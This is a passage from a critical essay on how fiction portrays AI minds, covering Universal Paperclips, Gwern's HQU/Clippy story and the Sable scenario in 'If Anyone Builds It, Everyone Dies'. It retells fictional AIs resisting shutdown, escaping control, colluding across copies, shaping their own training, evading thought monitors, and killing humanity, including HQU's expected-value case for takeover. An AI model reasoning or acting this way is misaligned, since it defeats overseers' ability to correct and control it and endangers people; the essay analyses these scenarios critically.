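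Lantz limits the display a little less strictly than Schmalzer suggests. The label on the cancer project includes the words "the trick is tricking cancer into curing itself." A musical project quotes "Daisy, Daisy," the song the computer HAL sings as it shuts down in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Wire Drones*, if only one drone exists, its status reads "Lonely." Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Swarm Computing* adds that a larger swarm can get bored, after which the player must spend at least 10,000 units of creativity to entertain it. During the war with the Drifters, the player can build a monument to the dead probes for 50 nonillion clips.

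Some of these labels are useful to the AI. A lonely drone won't do any extra computing, and the monument earns honor, which helps the player give the probes more trust. But an AI interested only in clips could use the status "insufficient drones" instead. The jokes come from someone who knows films and human moods, much as the narrator of *Malak* knew more than the drone.

### Thinking like the computer

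Schmalzer separates a game's rules, which he calls its system, from the fiction laid over them, which he calls its guise. Every computer game makes its player adapt to an inflexible program. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the guise of a plumber in a magical kingdom distracts from this. In *Universal Paperclips*, the guise is a computer following a rule, and the player has to follow the same rule. Schmalzer therefore thinks the game brings players especially close to what the critic Ted Friedman called thinking "like a computer."

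Schmalzer supports this with research on gambling. Slot machine players told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll about a "machine zone," a trance in which their worries and even their sense of their own bodies fade. Some felt that the machine was playing by itself while they watched. He finds similar conditions in Lantz's game. The paperclip count rises faster and faster, which keeps renewing the excitement, while the player has less and less to do. The AI keeps making clips when the player leaves the room, so it gets hard to say which of them is playing.

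Schmalzer also acknowledges a limit to his argument. The screen, the mouse and the written numbers are there for people, since a computer doesn't need to display its memory to itself and then read it. The interface translates what the program does into something people can see and press, which keeps them at a distance from the computer's own processes. He still finds the game a compelling account of what being a computer is like, but thinks it also makes players reflect on how they deal with computers.

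The machine zone seems to be the weaker part of the case. Gamblers value the trance because it relieves them of worries, but Bostrom's superintelligence need not have worries. It also plans far ahead and might talk its way out of confinement, which hardly suggests a trance. An alert player working out what to buy next is more like this machine than a dazed player watching the count go up.

The Universal Paperclips Wiki has plenty of evidence of the second kind of player. Its strategy guide explains how much memory each project requires and when an AutoClipper isn't worth the money. A relaxed player may need three to five hours to release the HypnoDrones, while an efficient one can do it in 50 minutes. The guide's first advice is to get an autoclicker, a separate program that presses the button ten or more times a second. Players who install one have noticed that pressing the button is only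 a means of getting clips, which is how the AI reasons when it buys its first AutoClipper.

This supports Schmalzer's view that the player's thinking comes to resemble the AI's, but this kind of reasoning is not unique to computers, since a shopkeeper who buys a faster till reasons the same way. Players learn from the game how a maximizer plans, and they can do so because they already know how to plan.

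Not every player feels like the AI. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes feeling, after a few hours of play and some new joint pain, more like an amateur researcher letting a confined AI borrow some processing power. On this reading, the AI uses the player as a component, which is reasonable given how much of the game the player spends clicking buttons as the program makes them available.

### Who wants the paperclips?

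Lantz claims the game does more than teach players about planning. Schmalzer and Vice both quote him as saying that an addictive game gives people firsthand experience of "what it means to be fully compelled by an arbitrary goal."

The goal is arbitrary, and *50 Years of Text Games* reports that two million people played the game and that many found they couldn't stop. But a person and a maximizer can keep making paperclips for different reasons, and changing the game is one way to tell those reasons apart.

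If Lantz had left out everything except the first button, someone clicking ten times a second would need about 10<sup>47</sup> years to make 30 septendecillion clips. Bostrom's machine would start at once if clicking were the best method available, but most people would close the browser within minutes because nothing new would ever happen.

Or suppose he had added a button that finishes the game immediately. If the button really produced all the clips, the AI would press it. Most players would leave it alone, or press it and feel cheated, even though it would give them the clips they were supposedly after.

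For the player, then, paperclips are an instrumental goal, and the final goal is something like enjoyment or finding out what comes next. Lantz more or less says this in 50 Years of Text Games, where he explains that players have no outside reason to want the number to rise, "except that it's fun to make this number go up." For Bostrom's machine, paperclips are the final goal. Even if it enjoyed making them, it would give up that enjoyment for one more clip.

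Some players do seem to care about little besides a number. Schmalzer describes *Number* (2013), by Tyler Glaiel, in which a number goes up by itself and players can spend it to make it go up faster. The game scholar Ian Bogost made *Cow Clicker* as a parody of Facebook games. It let people click on a cow once every six hours and, to Bogost's surprise, attracted more than 50,000 players within a few months. These games show how little novelty people need, but their players could still stop whenever they no longer enjoyed watching the number.

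Lantz's remark fits people who keep clicking after they have stopped enjoying it. Vice describes fatigue and numbness along with the satisfaction. But such players usually also want to go to bed, and they may resent the game for keeping them up. Bostrom thought competing drives like these might exempt people from his argument. A paperclip maximizer has no other wish that could make it regret the time spent making paperclips.

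In a Wired comment quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, Yudkowsky praised the game for showing people what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human." Although he had argued that people cannot feel their way into an alien mind, he had also said that they can understand natural selection by working out what it will do. The game is good at teaching that sort of understanding. Players learn why the AI would cure cancer and then kill the patients, but they feel curious, amused and a little guilty as they play, and the AI need not feel any of this.

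Unlike the women who watched Heider and Simmel's triangles, players of Lantz's game don't have to guess at a motive, because the AI acts on the players' own. It behaves consistently as a maximizer only because the game gives players almost nothing else to do.

### The Emperor of Drift

Another machine finally speaks after the last matter is gone. A new entry titled "Message from the Emperor of Drift" appears in the list of projects, where the player has been buying upgrades. It costs nothing, and six more entries follow it.

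The Emperor says that the Drifters are speaking "from deep inside yourself." They descend from the AI's probes, and Vice argues that they are part of the player, because some probes will always drift as they multiply. The Emperor calls the AI obedient and powerful and the Drifters quarrelsome and weak. It admits that the Drifters have lost the war, but says that the AI has run out of matter and no longer has any purpose, while its "noisy children" have too many. The Emperor offers the AI exile in a new world where it can go on living "with meaning and purpose," and in return the Drifters would keep what is left of this one.

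The Drifters are nonhuman probes, but they talk like a defeated people making a last appeal. Unlike the AI, they know what it is to want several things at once. Their offer of meaning seems to be aimed at the player, since Bostrom's machine would consider only which choice leads to more paperclips.

A player who accepts starts over with 10 percent more demand for paperclips or 10 percent faster creativity. Refusing permanently ends value drift, and the player can then take apart the AI's own equipment to make the last few clips.

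The AI's best choice depends on how its goal defines "paperclip" and "universe", which Lantz never specifies. If it values paperclips in any universe, exile looks much better, since another universe might yield another 30 septendecillion clips, while staying yields only what it can make from its remaining machines. But the Drifters might dismantle the clips it leaves behind, and one of the available worlds is a simulation, where clips might not count. If it values clips only in this universe, it should stay.

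Vice describes acceptance as a kind of enlightenment, in which the AI recognizes that its goal is arbitrary and starts treating it as a game. That fits a player who decides to play again, but the AI itself goes straight back to making paperclips, and nothing suggests that it wants them any less.

If the player refuses, the AI dismantles its remaining probes, drones and factories, then its strategy engine, quantum computer and processors, and finally its memory. According to Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Disassemble the Swarm*, the drones' statistics and controls vanish from the screen along with the drones. The rest of the display empties in the same way until little remains except the count, some wire and the original button.

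The AI has no reason to mind being made into paperclips. It protected itself as long as its survival led to more clips, and now its own parts are the last raw material. Face, in *Crystal Society*, had to stay alive to get what it wanted, but this AI's paperclips will still exist after it is gone.

The writer for Vice felt fear and grief while doing this, and compared the vanishing panels to body horror. With 92 inches of wire left, the writer clicked slowly and felt a kind of love, then clicked quickly and felt guilty. (Schmalzer counts 120 final clicks, so the number evidently varies.) These may be the strongest emotions in the game, and only the player feels them.

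Lantz had to fake the count shown in this ending. The game runs on JavaScript, which stores very large numbers only approximately. Near 30 septendecillion, the next number it can store is about 5 × 10<sup>39</sup> higher, so adding a single clip changes nothing. 50 Years of Text Games explains that Lantz wrote extra code to overwrite individual digits in the displayed count, so that it appears to slow down properly at the end. This is a small example of Schmalzer's point about interfaces, because the ending needs a display for someone to watch and the AI is not watching one.

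### A machine that can choose its aims

Lantz gives players of *Universal Paperclips* only one goal, though they can ignore it, and Vice mentions some who never expand beyond a modest business. By contrast, players of *Heart of the Machine*, a strategy game by Arcen Games that reached version 1.0 in March 2026, choose their own goals. They play a newly sentient AI in a future city and can decide, among other things, whether to help the human inhabitants or dominate them.

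This looks like a better way to let players be a machine, since nobody has told the machine what to want, but the machine still needs some basis for deciding. Bostrom's machine could judge an offer to change its goal because it already had a goal. A mind that wanted nothing would have no reason to prefer helping the city to ruling it, or to do anything. Only the player can supply a preference, and the player already has a lifetime of human ones.

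An AI character might want to install computers in a building where several families live. In Lantz's game, the player would compare the computing power gained with the trust lost, and the families would not appear on the screen. In a game with open aims, the player can pity the families, dislike their landlord, or wonder what the designer has written for someone who throws them out. Other people will recognize whichever of these reasons the player acts on. A player who spares the families and later shelters some fugitives has started to give the AI a kind character, and may refuse a useful act of cruelty because it would be out of character.

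The ship in *Aurora* believed that we find out what we have decided by acting, and players of an open game can discover a character in much the same way. That character is usually human, either their own or one they know from films. Designers encourage this by offering choices between mercy and power, which interest the people who buy games. A machine could care about having an odd or even number of warehouses as much as Bostrom's machine cares about paperclips, but that choice would not interest those buyers.

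Players could choose to be that machine anyway. They might decide that their AI cares only about owning an even number of warehouses, and refuse every alliance that would leave it with seven. To keep this up, they would have to ignore most of what the game offers, including the people they had started to like, and they would probably find it funny enough to tell their friends.

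## Gwern's Clippy story: a model that takes its motives from text

Players of *Heart of the Machine* have to supply the machine's preferences themselves. In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI model called HQU gets its ideas from the internet. It reads an old web page about an evil AI and begins to suspect that the page is about HQU.

Branwen, who writes about AI and statistics and usually goes by Gwern, set out to show an AI taking over the world very quickly using only methods that researchers had in 2022. The title plays on Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that interrupted Microsoft Office users with offers of help. Writers on AI risk had borrowed the name for the paperclip maximizer, the machine that players play as in *Universal Paperclips*.

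The story begins with a researcher at a giant company, MoogleBook, who is annoyed that an anonymous reviewer wants error bars in his paper. To get them, he starts another run of an experiment in which a program tries many learning systems and keeps the best. International rules restrict larger runs, but his stays under the limit. Asking for permission would take a month, so he would miss his chance to answer the reviewer.

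### How HQU comes to suspect that it is Clippy

HQU earns rewards for doing well on tasks and also trains by predicting text from the web. One training passage, a dialogue with an evil AI named Clippy, describes how a powerful AI might do its job properly at first and then make a "treacherous turn" toward some arbitrary goal, such as manufacturing paperclips.

To predict Clippy's next words, HQU has to work out what a character like Clippy would want. *Clippy²*, a forum post that reproduces the story's central passages, quotes the narrator calling this kind of model "an exquisite roleplayer." But a novelist can write a murderer's dialogue without murdering anyone, so Gwern needs another step to explain why HQU would act on the part as well as play it.

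That step also comes from prediction. A model can predict a text better if it can infer the circumstances behind the text, so HQU is always guessing at the real state of the world. The page concerns a powerful AI that has so far done its tasks as intended, as HQU has, so HQU "begins to consider the delusional possibility that HQU is like a Clippy."

HQU then imagines how things would end for Clippy. Clippy would take control of its computers, raise its own reward and take over the world so that nobody could interrupt it. The part of HQU that estimates future rewards returns a higher figure than HQU has ever received. HQU still doesn't know whether it is Clippy, but the narrator says that even if the chance is tiny, "the expected value is astronomical."

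An expected value is a reward multiplied by its probability. Suppose HQU can earn 1,000 points for certain by continuing its tasks, but assigns a one-in-a-million probability to being Clippy, who would earn a trillion points by taking over the world. The takeover then has an expected value of a million points, a thousand times the value of the tasks, even though HQU rates the idea as almost certainly false. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued similarly for belief in God, on the grounds that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

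HQU escapes onto other computers, and the narrator starts calling it Clippy. It kills everyone and begins to cover the world with more computers.

### A plan without the paperclips

Clippy in the old web page wanted paperclips, but HQU fills the world with computers. HQU pursued a high score before it read the page and still does afterward. It takes a name and a plan from the page, copying the instrumental goal of taking over the world from a story about a machine with a different final goal.

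It is then unclear why HQU's identity matters. If taking over the world would bring enormous rewards to any AI that managed it, HQU has a reason to try whether or not it is Clippy. In the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a commenter called Algon gives roughly this reading, in which HQU notices that it is in "an analogous situation to Clippy at the start" and that Clippy's plan promises a high reward. But the narrator's line about a tiny chance of being Clippy suggests the stranger idea that the reward depends on who HQU is.

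Removing the page from HQU's training text would help distinguish these readings. If HQU has to believe that it may be Clippy, it would probably have continued its tasks. If it only needs the plan, a system clever enough to carry out the plan would probably think of it eventually. Another commenter, who liked the story a lot, thought that HQU's motive didn't really make sense but that readers could substitute a different one. A different motive may make the takeover plausible, but then the story doesn't need its most original part.

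### What the verbs do

An outside narrator, not HQU, tells the story and can report anyone's thoughts, beginning with the researcher's irritation at his reviewer. When the story turns to HQU, the narrator knows more than HQU does, since he calls the suspicion delusional while HQU is still considering it.

This narrator mixes the vocabulary of research papers with that of ordinary psychology, sometimes in one sentence. HQU "applies its reward estimator," which the narrator places, in a parenthesis, in "opaque parts of its countless MLP parameters." (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a common component of neural networks, and its parameters are the numbers adjusted in training.) By the end of the sentence, HQU "observes the obvious outcome." Calling an outcome "obvious" implies that someone finds it obvious, while an estimator need only return a number. The narrator also says that HQU has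 "binged" on internet data about AIs, a word normally used for human overindulgence.

Without the verbs of wanting and thinking, the scene might go like this:

> The input contained a dialogue with a fictional AI. The network assigned higher probability to continuations that matched the AI's position. The reward estimator returned its highest value so far for a sequence in which the AI controlled its own hardware. The program selected actions that led toward that sequence.

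This version leaves out the suspicion. Readers learn from the verb "suspect" that HQU has some picture of itself, has compared it with Clippy, and might change its mind given more evidence. The verb also helps them guess what comes next, because anyone who suspected they were the villain would probably not tell the people in charge. The technical version gives readers little basis for that guess. It also loses the joke that HQU, like Don Quixote, has read too many stories of one kind and taken itself for a character in them.

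But in the last two sentences of the technical version, a prediction about a character in a text turns into a choice about what the system itself will do, and nothing explains the change. This gap is easy to miss in Gwern's telling when HQU "considers" whether it is Clippy, because readers know what it is like to see themselves in a book and act differently afterward.

It is also unclear what the name "HQU" refers to. One LessWrong commenter, who had read many of the papers behind the story, reread the opening sections several times and still couldn't work it out. HQU might be the program that searches for good learning systems, a system found by the search, or a single run of that system, so it is unclear which of them does the suspecting. Assuming that HQU is one mind would be similar to Dr. Naresh's mistake in *Crystal Society*, where he took several processes in one robot for a single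 mind.

Even the story's technical terms can be ambiguous. The narrator mentions "learning implicit tree search à la MuZero." MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, examines possible sequences of moves before choosing a move, and trains its neural network to predict the results of that search. On LessWrong, LGS objected that programmers had built the search into MuZero, and that nothing showed its network had learned to search by itself. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that a network trained to match the results of a search might have learned to run one internally. LGS would have changed position if the network could beat humans at Go without the built-in search. They disagreed about whether the network itself plans, a question the technical language sounds as if it avoids.

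### "It's not really conscious"

Well into the takeover, the narrator pauses to say that the machine "doesn't really think or plan" and isn't really conscious. The narrator calls it only a vast pile of numbers that mindless optimization produced from a small program. One reader asked on LessWrong whether Gwern believed this or was mocking people who do.

Gwern, who evidently wrote the reply, said it was mockery of people who say an AI is "just" something or can never "really" do something else. On this view, such words matter for safety only if they identify a task the machine will fail at. If a machine can direct a fleet of robots without being conscious, consciousness makes no difference to how dangerous it is.

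The joke treats the claim that the machine can't plan like the claim that it has no experiences. The takeover is good evidence against the first, because planning shows in what a machine achieves, but much weaker evidence against the second. In his reply, Gwern doesn't claim that the machine has experiences, and he proposes dropping the subject from discussions of AI safety, though a story about Murderbot could hardly leave it out. The reader who had asked agreed that consciousness was irrelevant to safety, but thought it would still matter in deciding how to treat powerful AIs and whether to give them rights.

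Watts's narrator was serious in denying that the drone in *Malak* was awake. Gwern's narrator makes its denial after pages describing what the machine imagines and suspects, so readers who have accepted those descriptions will hear the irony. The change of name also prepares them. Yitz, another LessWrong commenter, found the slow shift from "HQU" to "Clippy" "delightfully chilling." It replaces what sounds like a label on an experiment with a character's name. Once the narrator uses only "Clippy," it speaks as though the possibility it had called delusional were true.

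### Hidden links

According to *Clippy²*, Gwern wanted to "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning" so that research results would look strange again to specialists who had stopped finding them remarkable.

The story contains many links, many of them to research papers, but the page hides them until the reader reaches the end or moves the cursor over one. Gwern explained on LessWrong that readers were meant to first think the story "super fake and made up technobabble," then reread it and discover how much of it came from real papers. Gwern also admitted to probably overestimating how many people would read it twice.

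Jiro, a commenter, called the links a Gish gallop, a debating tactic that buries an opponent under more claims than anyone can check. Someone else answered that a Gish gallop jumps between separate arguments, whereas these links support successive steps of one argument. That seems a fair defense of Gwern's intentions, but a paper showing that one step is possible doesn't show that all the steps would happen in one run.

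### Whose anthropomorphism?

Yudkowsky complained that writers give aliens human minds without noticing. Gwern anticipates this complaint by making HQU's humanlike behavior part of the plot. HQU acts the way people imagine an evil AI would because it has read human fiction. Those fictional villains are odd models for an AI to imitate, since they are human ideas of something inhuman.

Don Quixote's books explain why he attacks windmills, but he must already have wanted glory for them to affect him that way. Similarly, HQU must already want as much reward as possible and be inclined to ask what it itself is, since the web page supplies neither trait.

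One LessWrong commenter doubted that training would produce a system that calculates future rewards and pursues the largest. Rewards strengthen whatever a system was doing when it received them, which needn't include that kind of planning. A dog that has learned to sit for biscuits isn't necessarily planning how to get as many biscuits as possible.

The critical essay *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* grants that a model could develop an "I," but denies that an agent can work out its own reward function, the rule that determines what counts as a reward for it. The essay argues that people don't understand theirs, as they show whenever they do something that soon makes them miserable, and that sperm whales don't either. A commenter replied that a digital mind would have an easier time because brains consist of neurons, which are hard to rearrange. That explains how HQU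 might alter its rewards more easily than a whale could, but HQU would still have to find out what they were.

Even if HQU wants reward and understands how it gets it, it can find other characters to copy on the internet. Yitz suggested that, by the story's logic, the remedy would be to fill the web with plausible stories about friendly AIs. Someone replied that HQU picks the character whose plan promises the most reward, and that friendly AIs have complicated aims unlike its own. The commenter mlogan thought HQU should at least try being friendly first. If it later turned out to be Clippy, it could still get the trillion points, whereas attacking early could lose whatever a friendly AI might have earned. This is a good objection to the wager, though mlogan conceded that such an AI would still make sure nobody could turn it off.

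HQU therefore gets its plan and villainous manner from its training text, but its appetite for reward comes from Gwern. This needn't be anthropomorphism, because Gwern bases the appetite on a theory about what training does to machines, not on what people are like. If the theory is wrong, HQU's motive has no better grounds than the malice of an ordinary film robot. Whether real models take on characters from their training text is a separate question. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised it in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* and still calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

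A commenter called iceman tried the friendly remedy as a joke, in a comment evidently meant for future AIs. There, iceman assured them that they were more likely to be CelestAI than Clippy, because people discuss *My Little Pony* online more than they discuss paperclips. CelestAI, from the fan fiction *Friendship Is Optimal*, satisfies human values "through friendship and ponies." Along with links to the episodes, iceman recommended transcripts for any reader that couldn't process video yet, and promised that humans in CelestAI's care could stay human if they wanted. Someone replied in the same style, insisting that they would be better off as ponies.

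## The Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Sable, the machine at the center of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), develops its drives through training on games and hard problems, and it ends up killing everyone. Unlike HQU in Gwern's story, which finds its plan in an old web page about an evil AI, Sable doesn't take its plan from an existing text.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, Yudkowsky founded the institute under another name in 2000, when he hoped to build a superintelligence. He and Soares now want an international ban on any research that could lead to one. The first part of their book explains why they think a superintelligence would kill everyone, and the last part discusses what to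 do about it. The middle part is a story in three chapters.

Yudkowsky and Soares want their story to change what readers believe about the world, whereas Wells never offered Murderbot as a guide to real machines. They need Sable to be strange, because they argue that AI will end up with goals nobody intended, but they also need ordinary readers to follow it from a laboratory test to human extinction. Yudkowsky knew the risks, having warned in 2007 against treating invented events as evidence.

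### Sixteen hours and three years

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the plot in detail. In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable. Unlike earlier AIs, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on at once, and reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. The engineers leave it running overnight on 200,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, with a set of hard mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

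Sable uses about 13,000 of its parallel lines of thought for the assigned mathematics, which is 6.5 percent of the machine if each processor runs one line. It uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve how it thinks. About an hour in, its way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring no longer detects the thoughts it was meant to catch. Sable concludes that it could accomplish more without its restrictions. It can't simply leave, so it does that night's work in a way that will influence how the company trains it next.

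The engineers are pleased with the results, and within days corporate customers are running copies of Sable. The copies begin to cooperate and get a version out of Galvanic's control. They collect money and computing power, befriend lonely people and hold back rival AI projects. When some rivals prove too hard to reach, Sable causes a pandemic that gives its victims cancer. People need AI to design their treatments, so they hand over every suitable chip, and robots replace the workers who have died.

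Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to make itself smarter without changing what it wants, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence. It fills the planet with machinery and boils the oceans to cool its reactors. Anyone still alive dies, probably because Sable kills them deliberately but possibly as a side effect.

Sable is at the center of most of the scenario. Galvanic's engineers set up the test and reappear the next morning. People get the closest attention during the outbreak, when a researcher, a distracted security monitor and some neighbors playing the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult all help the disease spread. SuperSummary's long account names none of them. The chapter then shifts to the second person, and your AI doctor has just told you that you have cancer. The last chapter returns to the machine and ends with distant aliens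 who find whole galaxies already taken and wish that Earth had never existed.

The narrators are Yudkowsky and Soares, who know what Sable is thinking, how the engineers feel and what the aliens regret. They tell the story mainly from Sable's point of view, but switch to people's when they need somebody to suffer the consequences. Making that somebody "you" is sensible, because Sable has no feelings for readers to share as the plan succeeds, and the researcher appears too briefly for anyone to mourn him. Using "you" lets them draw on the reader's own fear of a diagnosis.

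### "Not that much like a human, inside"

The story's main description of Sable's character comes early in the overnight run. Training has given Sable tendencies "to pursue knowledge and skill," to probe the boundaries of every problem, and "to never waste a scarce resource." Out of context, these could sound like admirable traits. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the passage on the book's website, in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*

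They withdraw the comparison to a human in the next paragraph. They write that Sable isn't learning only to find new approaches to the mathematics, and it isn't learning for the joy of it either, because "Sable does not work that much like a human, inside."

Watts's narrator made similar corrections in *Malak*, but he could always describe sound frequencies and body counts instead. Yudkowsky and Soares have fewer such details to use. They rule out joy without describing anything in its place, so the word "tendencies" is a reader's only clue to what pursuing knowledge is like for Sable.

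The book does prepare readers for one important verb, "want." *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes its explanation that when the chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and wins, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win." *jdp reviews iabied* complains that an entire chapter goes to defending this use of "want," which concerns only what a system does. But the definition helps once Sable appears, because by the second part readers know that a machine can want something without feeling a longing for it. Gwern's narrator, by contrast, never explained in what sense HQU "suspected" anything.

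The definition covers only one of the many verbs the story needs. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces passages in which Sable also "knows" what Galvanic will do tomorrow. The sentence in which Sable considers how to influence its future copies includes the word "perhaps," which could express Sable's own caution or the authors' uncertainty about whether the method would work. Novelists often blur a narrator and a character in this way, and it makes readers feel that they are inside somebody's head.

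Later Sable builds a specialist AI that is smarter than Sable in biomedicine but "lobotomized so as to follow orders." The word "lobotomized" suggests an injury to a person. Sable is now in Galvanic's position, as the owner of a useful mind that it doesn't quite trust.

### Fourteen thousand years in fifteen minutes

Sable speaks English but does most of its reasoning in *vectors*, which are ordered lists of numbers. Each of its vectors contains 16,384 numbers. People in AI often call this kind of private code "neuralese."

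According to the passages in AI in Context, each of the 200,000 processors produces 100 vectors a second. Together they produce 20 million a second, or 1.152 trillion over the 16-hour run. To compare this with human thought, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that one vector is worth one English word and that a person thinks 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day. That comes to 192,000 words a day, or about 70 million a year.

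| Part of the run | Vectors | Time a person would need |
|---|---|---|
| The first second | 20 million | 104 days |
| The first hour | 72 billion | About 1,000 years |
| All 16 hours | 1.152 trillion | About 16,400 years |

The book's own figure for the whole run is fourteen thousand years. Exactly one trillion vectors would give that figure, so the book seems to round the count down before dividing. It adds that the true figure would be much longer if a list of 16,384 numbers can hold more meaning than a word, which seems likely.

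The table makes it easier to believe that Sable invents a new way of thinking after only an hour, because by the book's conversion Sable has had about a thousand years.

The book covers this night in roughly ten pages, or about 3,000 words at 300 words a page. Each word stands for about 384 million vectors. The imaginary person who needed fourteen thousand years for Sable's thoughts could read the English version in 15 minutes.

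Sable has far too many thoughts for even a faithful translator to include them all, so the narration has to select. The ship in *Aurora* has the same problem with its passengers and solves it by following one girl. Yudkowsky and Soares follow the thoughts about escape. Most of Sable's trillion vectors presumably concern lemmas, memory and ways of checking work, but readers hear mainly about the few that will matter to humans. Sable therefore seems preoccupied with escaping, though it may have spent most of the night on mathematical work.

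*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also has to present thoughts that it says nobody could read, and it does so by comparison. After the first hour, Sable's new language differs from its old one as the language of science differs from that of folk theory. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes the book's example, in which people stop thinking about gods who throw lightning and start thinking about electrical discharges in a storm. An alarm set to detect thoughts about gods will miss thoughts about electrical discharges.

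The comparison explains clearly why the monitoring fails, and it does so without narrating any of Sable's thoughts. But it comes from human history, and readers can imagine the change because people have made it and both the priest and the physicist were human. It shows how much Sable has changed but leaves open how different either version was from its human readers.

### A story with x in it

Readers know what Face and Lantz's AI wanted, but it is much harder to say what Sable wants for its own sake. SuperSummary mentions Sable's preferences and strategies for getting more of what it wants, but never says what that is. According to jdp, the book never uses the word "paperclip" and instead predicts that an AI would have some set of favorite things and want to fill the world with them.

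An earlier chapter suggests what such favorites might be. Alexander describes its invented chatbot, Mink, whose makers train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat with delight. In others it prefers artificial partners, angry ones, or strings of nonsense that it registers as more engaging than any conversation. The book argues that nobody could tell in advance which of these the training would produce.

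Whatever Sable's final goal is, Sable will achieve more of it if nobody can switch it off, if it has money and chips, and if no rival AI wants the same resources for something else. These are instrumental goals, and readers can follow them without knowing the final goal. Sable avoids attention because people who noticed it might interfere, and it would have no reason to hide if they couldn't. Murderbot also avoids attention, but it does so because it hates being looked at, and it would still hide if nobody could interfere.

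A commenter on jdp's review calls the alienness of the machine's mind "a total red herring," arguing that a very humanlike mind would be just as dangerous if it included a superhuman planner bent on solving some problem regardless of the consequences. That seems right about the middle of the story. Between the laboratory and the pandemic, an ambitious human with Sable's abilities could follow much the same plan.

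The ending also requires Sable to want x without limit and to give people little or no weight. The flood controller that cared only about its gauge would lock out a repair crew, but it would have no use for other planets unless it also wanted to be ever more certain of the gauge, in which case it might never stop adding guards. A machine that wanted a great deal of x but was also mildly fond of people might leave them the Earth. Legible instrumental goals can therefore show how a machine like Sable would proceed, but not that training is likely to produce one. The story begins after training has already done so.

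Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website that the story draws on three earlier chapters, which argue in turn that capable AIs will pursue ends of their own, that these ends will be odd, and that even small oddities would lead an AI to prefer a world without people. Collier quotes their remark that flourishing people are not the most efficient way to fulfill alien purposes, so an AI would no more happen to create them than humans would happen to build houses with a prime number of stones.

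Transformer's review objects that the book does not compellingly explain why humans keep monkeys around, though people are far more powerful and might be better off without them. A reader answered that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, and that people plainly value monkeys less than timber and farmland. Kraus questions the book's comparison of AI training to natural selection, which favored reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. He notes that evolution, unlike training, had no engineer watching who could pause it to run tests and make changes.

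### "More plausible, and thus less realistic"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't claim that the Sable scenario will happen as told. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, says the scenario was chosen because it is "plausible and easy to write." Every detail about the future could be wrong, and a near date avoided the need to invent decades of history. The page sketches three other openings: a breakthrough in memory or learning, a decade of stagnation followed by a new algorithm, and slow progress without a breakthrough until AIs working together could cut people out if they tried.

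Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be messy and full of details that would sound absurd in fiction. "No, the story we chose to tell is more plausible, and thus less realistic," they write. This makes sense if "plausible" means easy for a reader to believe and "realistic" means like the way things really go. As an example, they give a headline they could never have used in the story, in which Sable gets a pornographic anime companion and a defense contract while another version of the chatbot identifies as Adolf Hitler. All of this had recently happened to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

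The scenario's slow pace is another concession. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes the scenario as "especially slow and comprehensible" among the plausible ones. The story could have had Galvanic order Sable to improve itself, and gone straight from the test run to the superintelligence.

Instead, Sable spends three years unable to make itself much smarter, because it can't be sure that a smarter version would still want x. It has the same problem with its successors that Galvanic has with Sable. This caution limits Sable's intelligence, as a natural law does for minds in Vinge's novels. The caution follows from the book's argument, which makes it a better device than most, but it also keeps the main character from becoming too smart for the authors to write.

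Once the limit is gone, the narration in the last chapter has much less scheming and much more engineering, such as how fast tiny factories can double and how much heat a planet can shed. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the website that the ending is their best guess at what is physically possible. They can't know what a superintelligence would think, so they work out what physics would let it do. In 2008, Yudkowsky had praised this way of understanding natural selection, and the final chapter applies it to a machine.

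The story is also unusual because Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid settling on one course of events, something Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that fiction requires. Sable escapes Galvanic's control by one of several methods and pays for its computers with some combination of crime and diverted capacity. In *The title is reasonable*, a defense of the book on LessWrong, Raemon (2025) admires how Yudkowsky and Soares let a skeptic rule out the first few options, then offer a few more, all of which the AI probably tries.

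Suppose a takeover needs six steps to succeed, and any one method has an even chance of working at its step. A plan with one method per step succeeds one time in 64. With five independent methods at each step, at least one works about 97 percent of the time, and the whole plan succeeds about 83 percent of the time. This improvement depends on the methods being independent. If a single precaution would defeat all five methods at each step, having five is no better than having one, and the chance drops back to one in 64. Kraus reads the story with this in mind and finds in each of Sable's successes a suggestion for stopping it, such as better security at AI companies and biology laboratories.

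Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories, all ending in ruin, might convince readers more than a single story would. But a hundred stories by the same two people would share the same assumptions, so their agreement would prove little. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write detailed optimistic stories, and report that in their experience these make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. Whether the AI in those stories is unrealistic depends on the arguments in the first part of the book, which the two acknowledge "ultimately carry the case."

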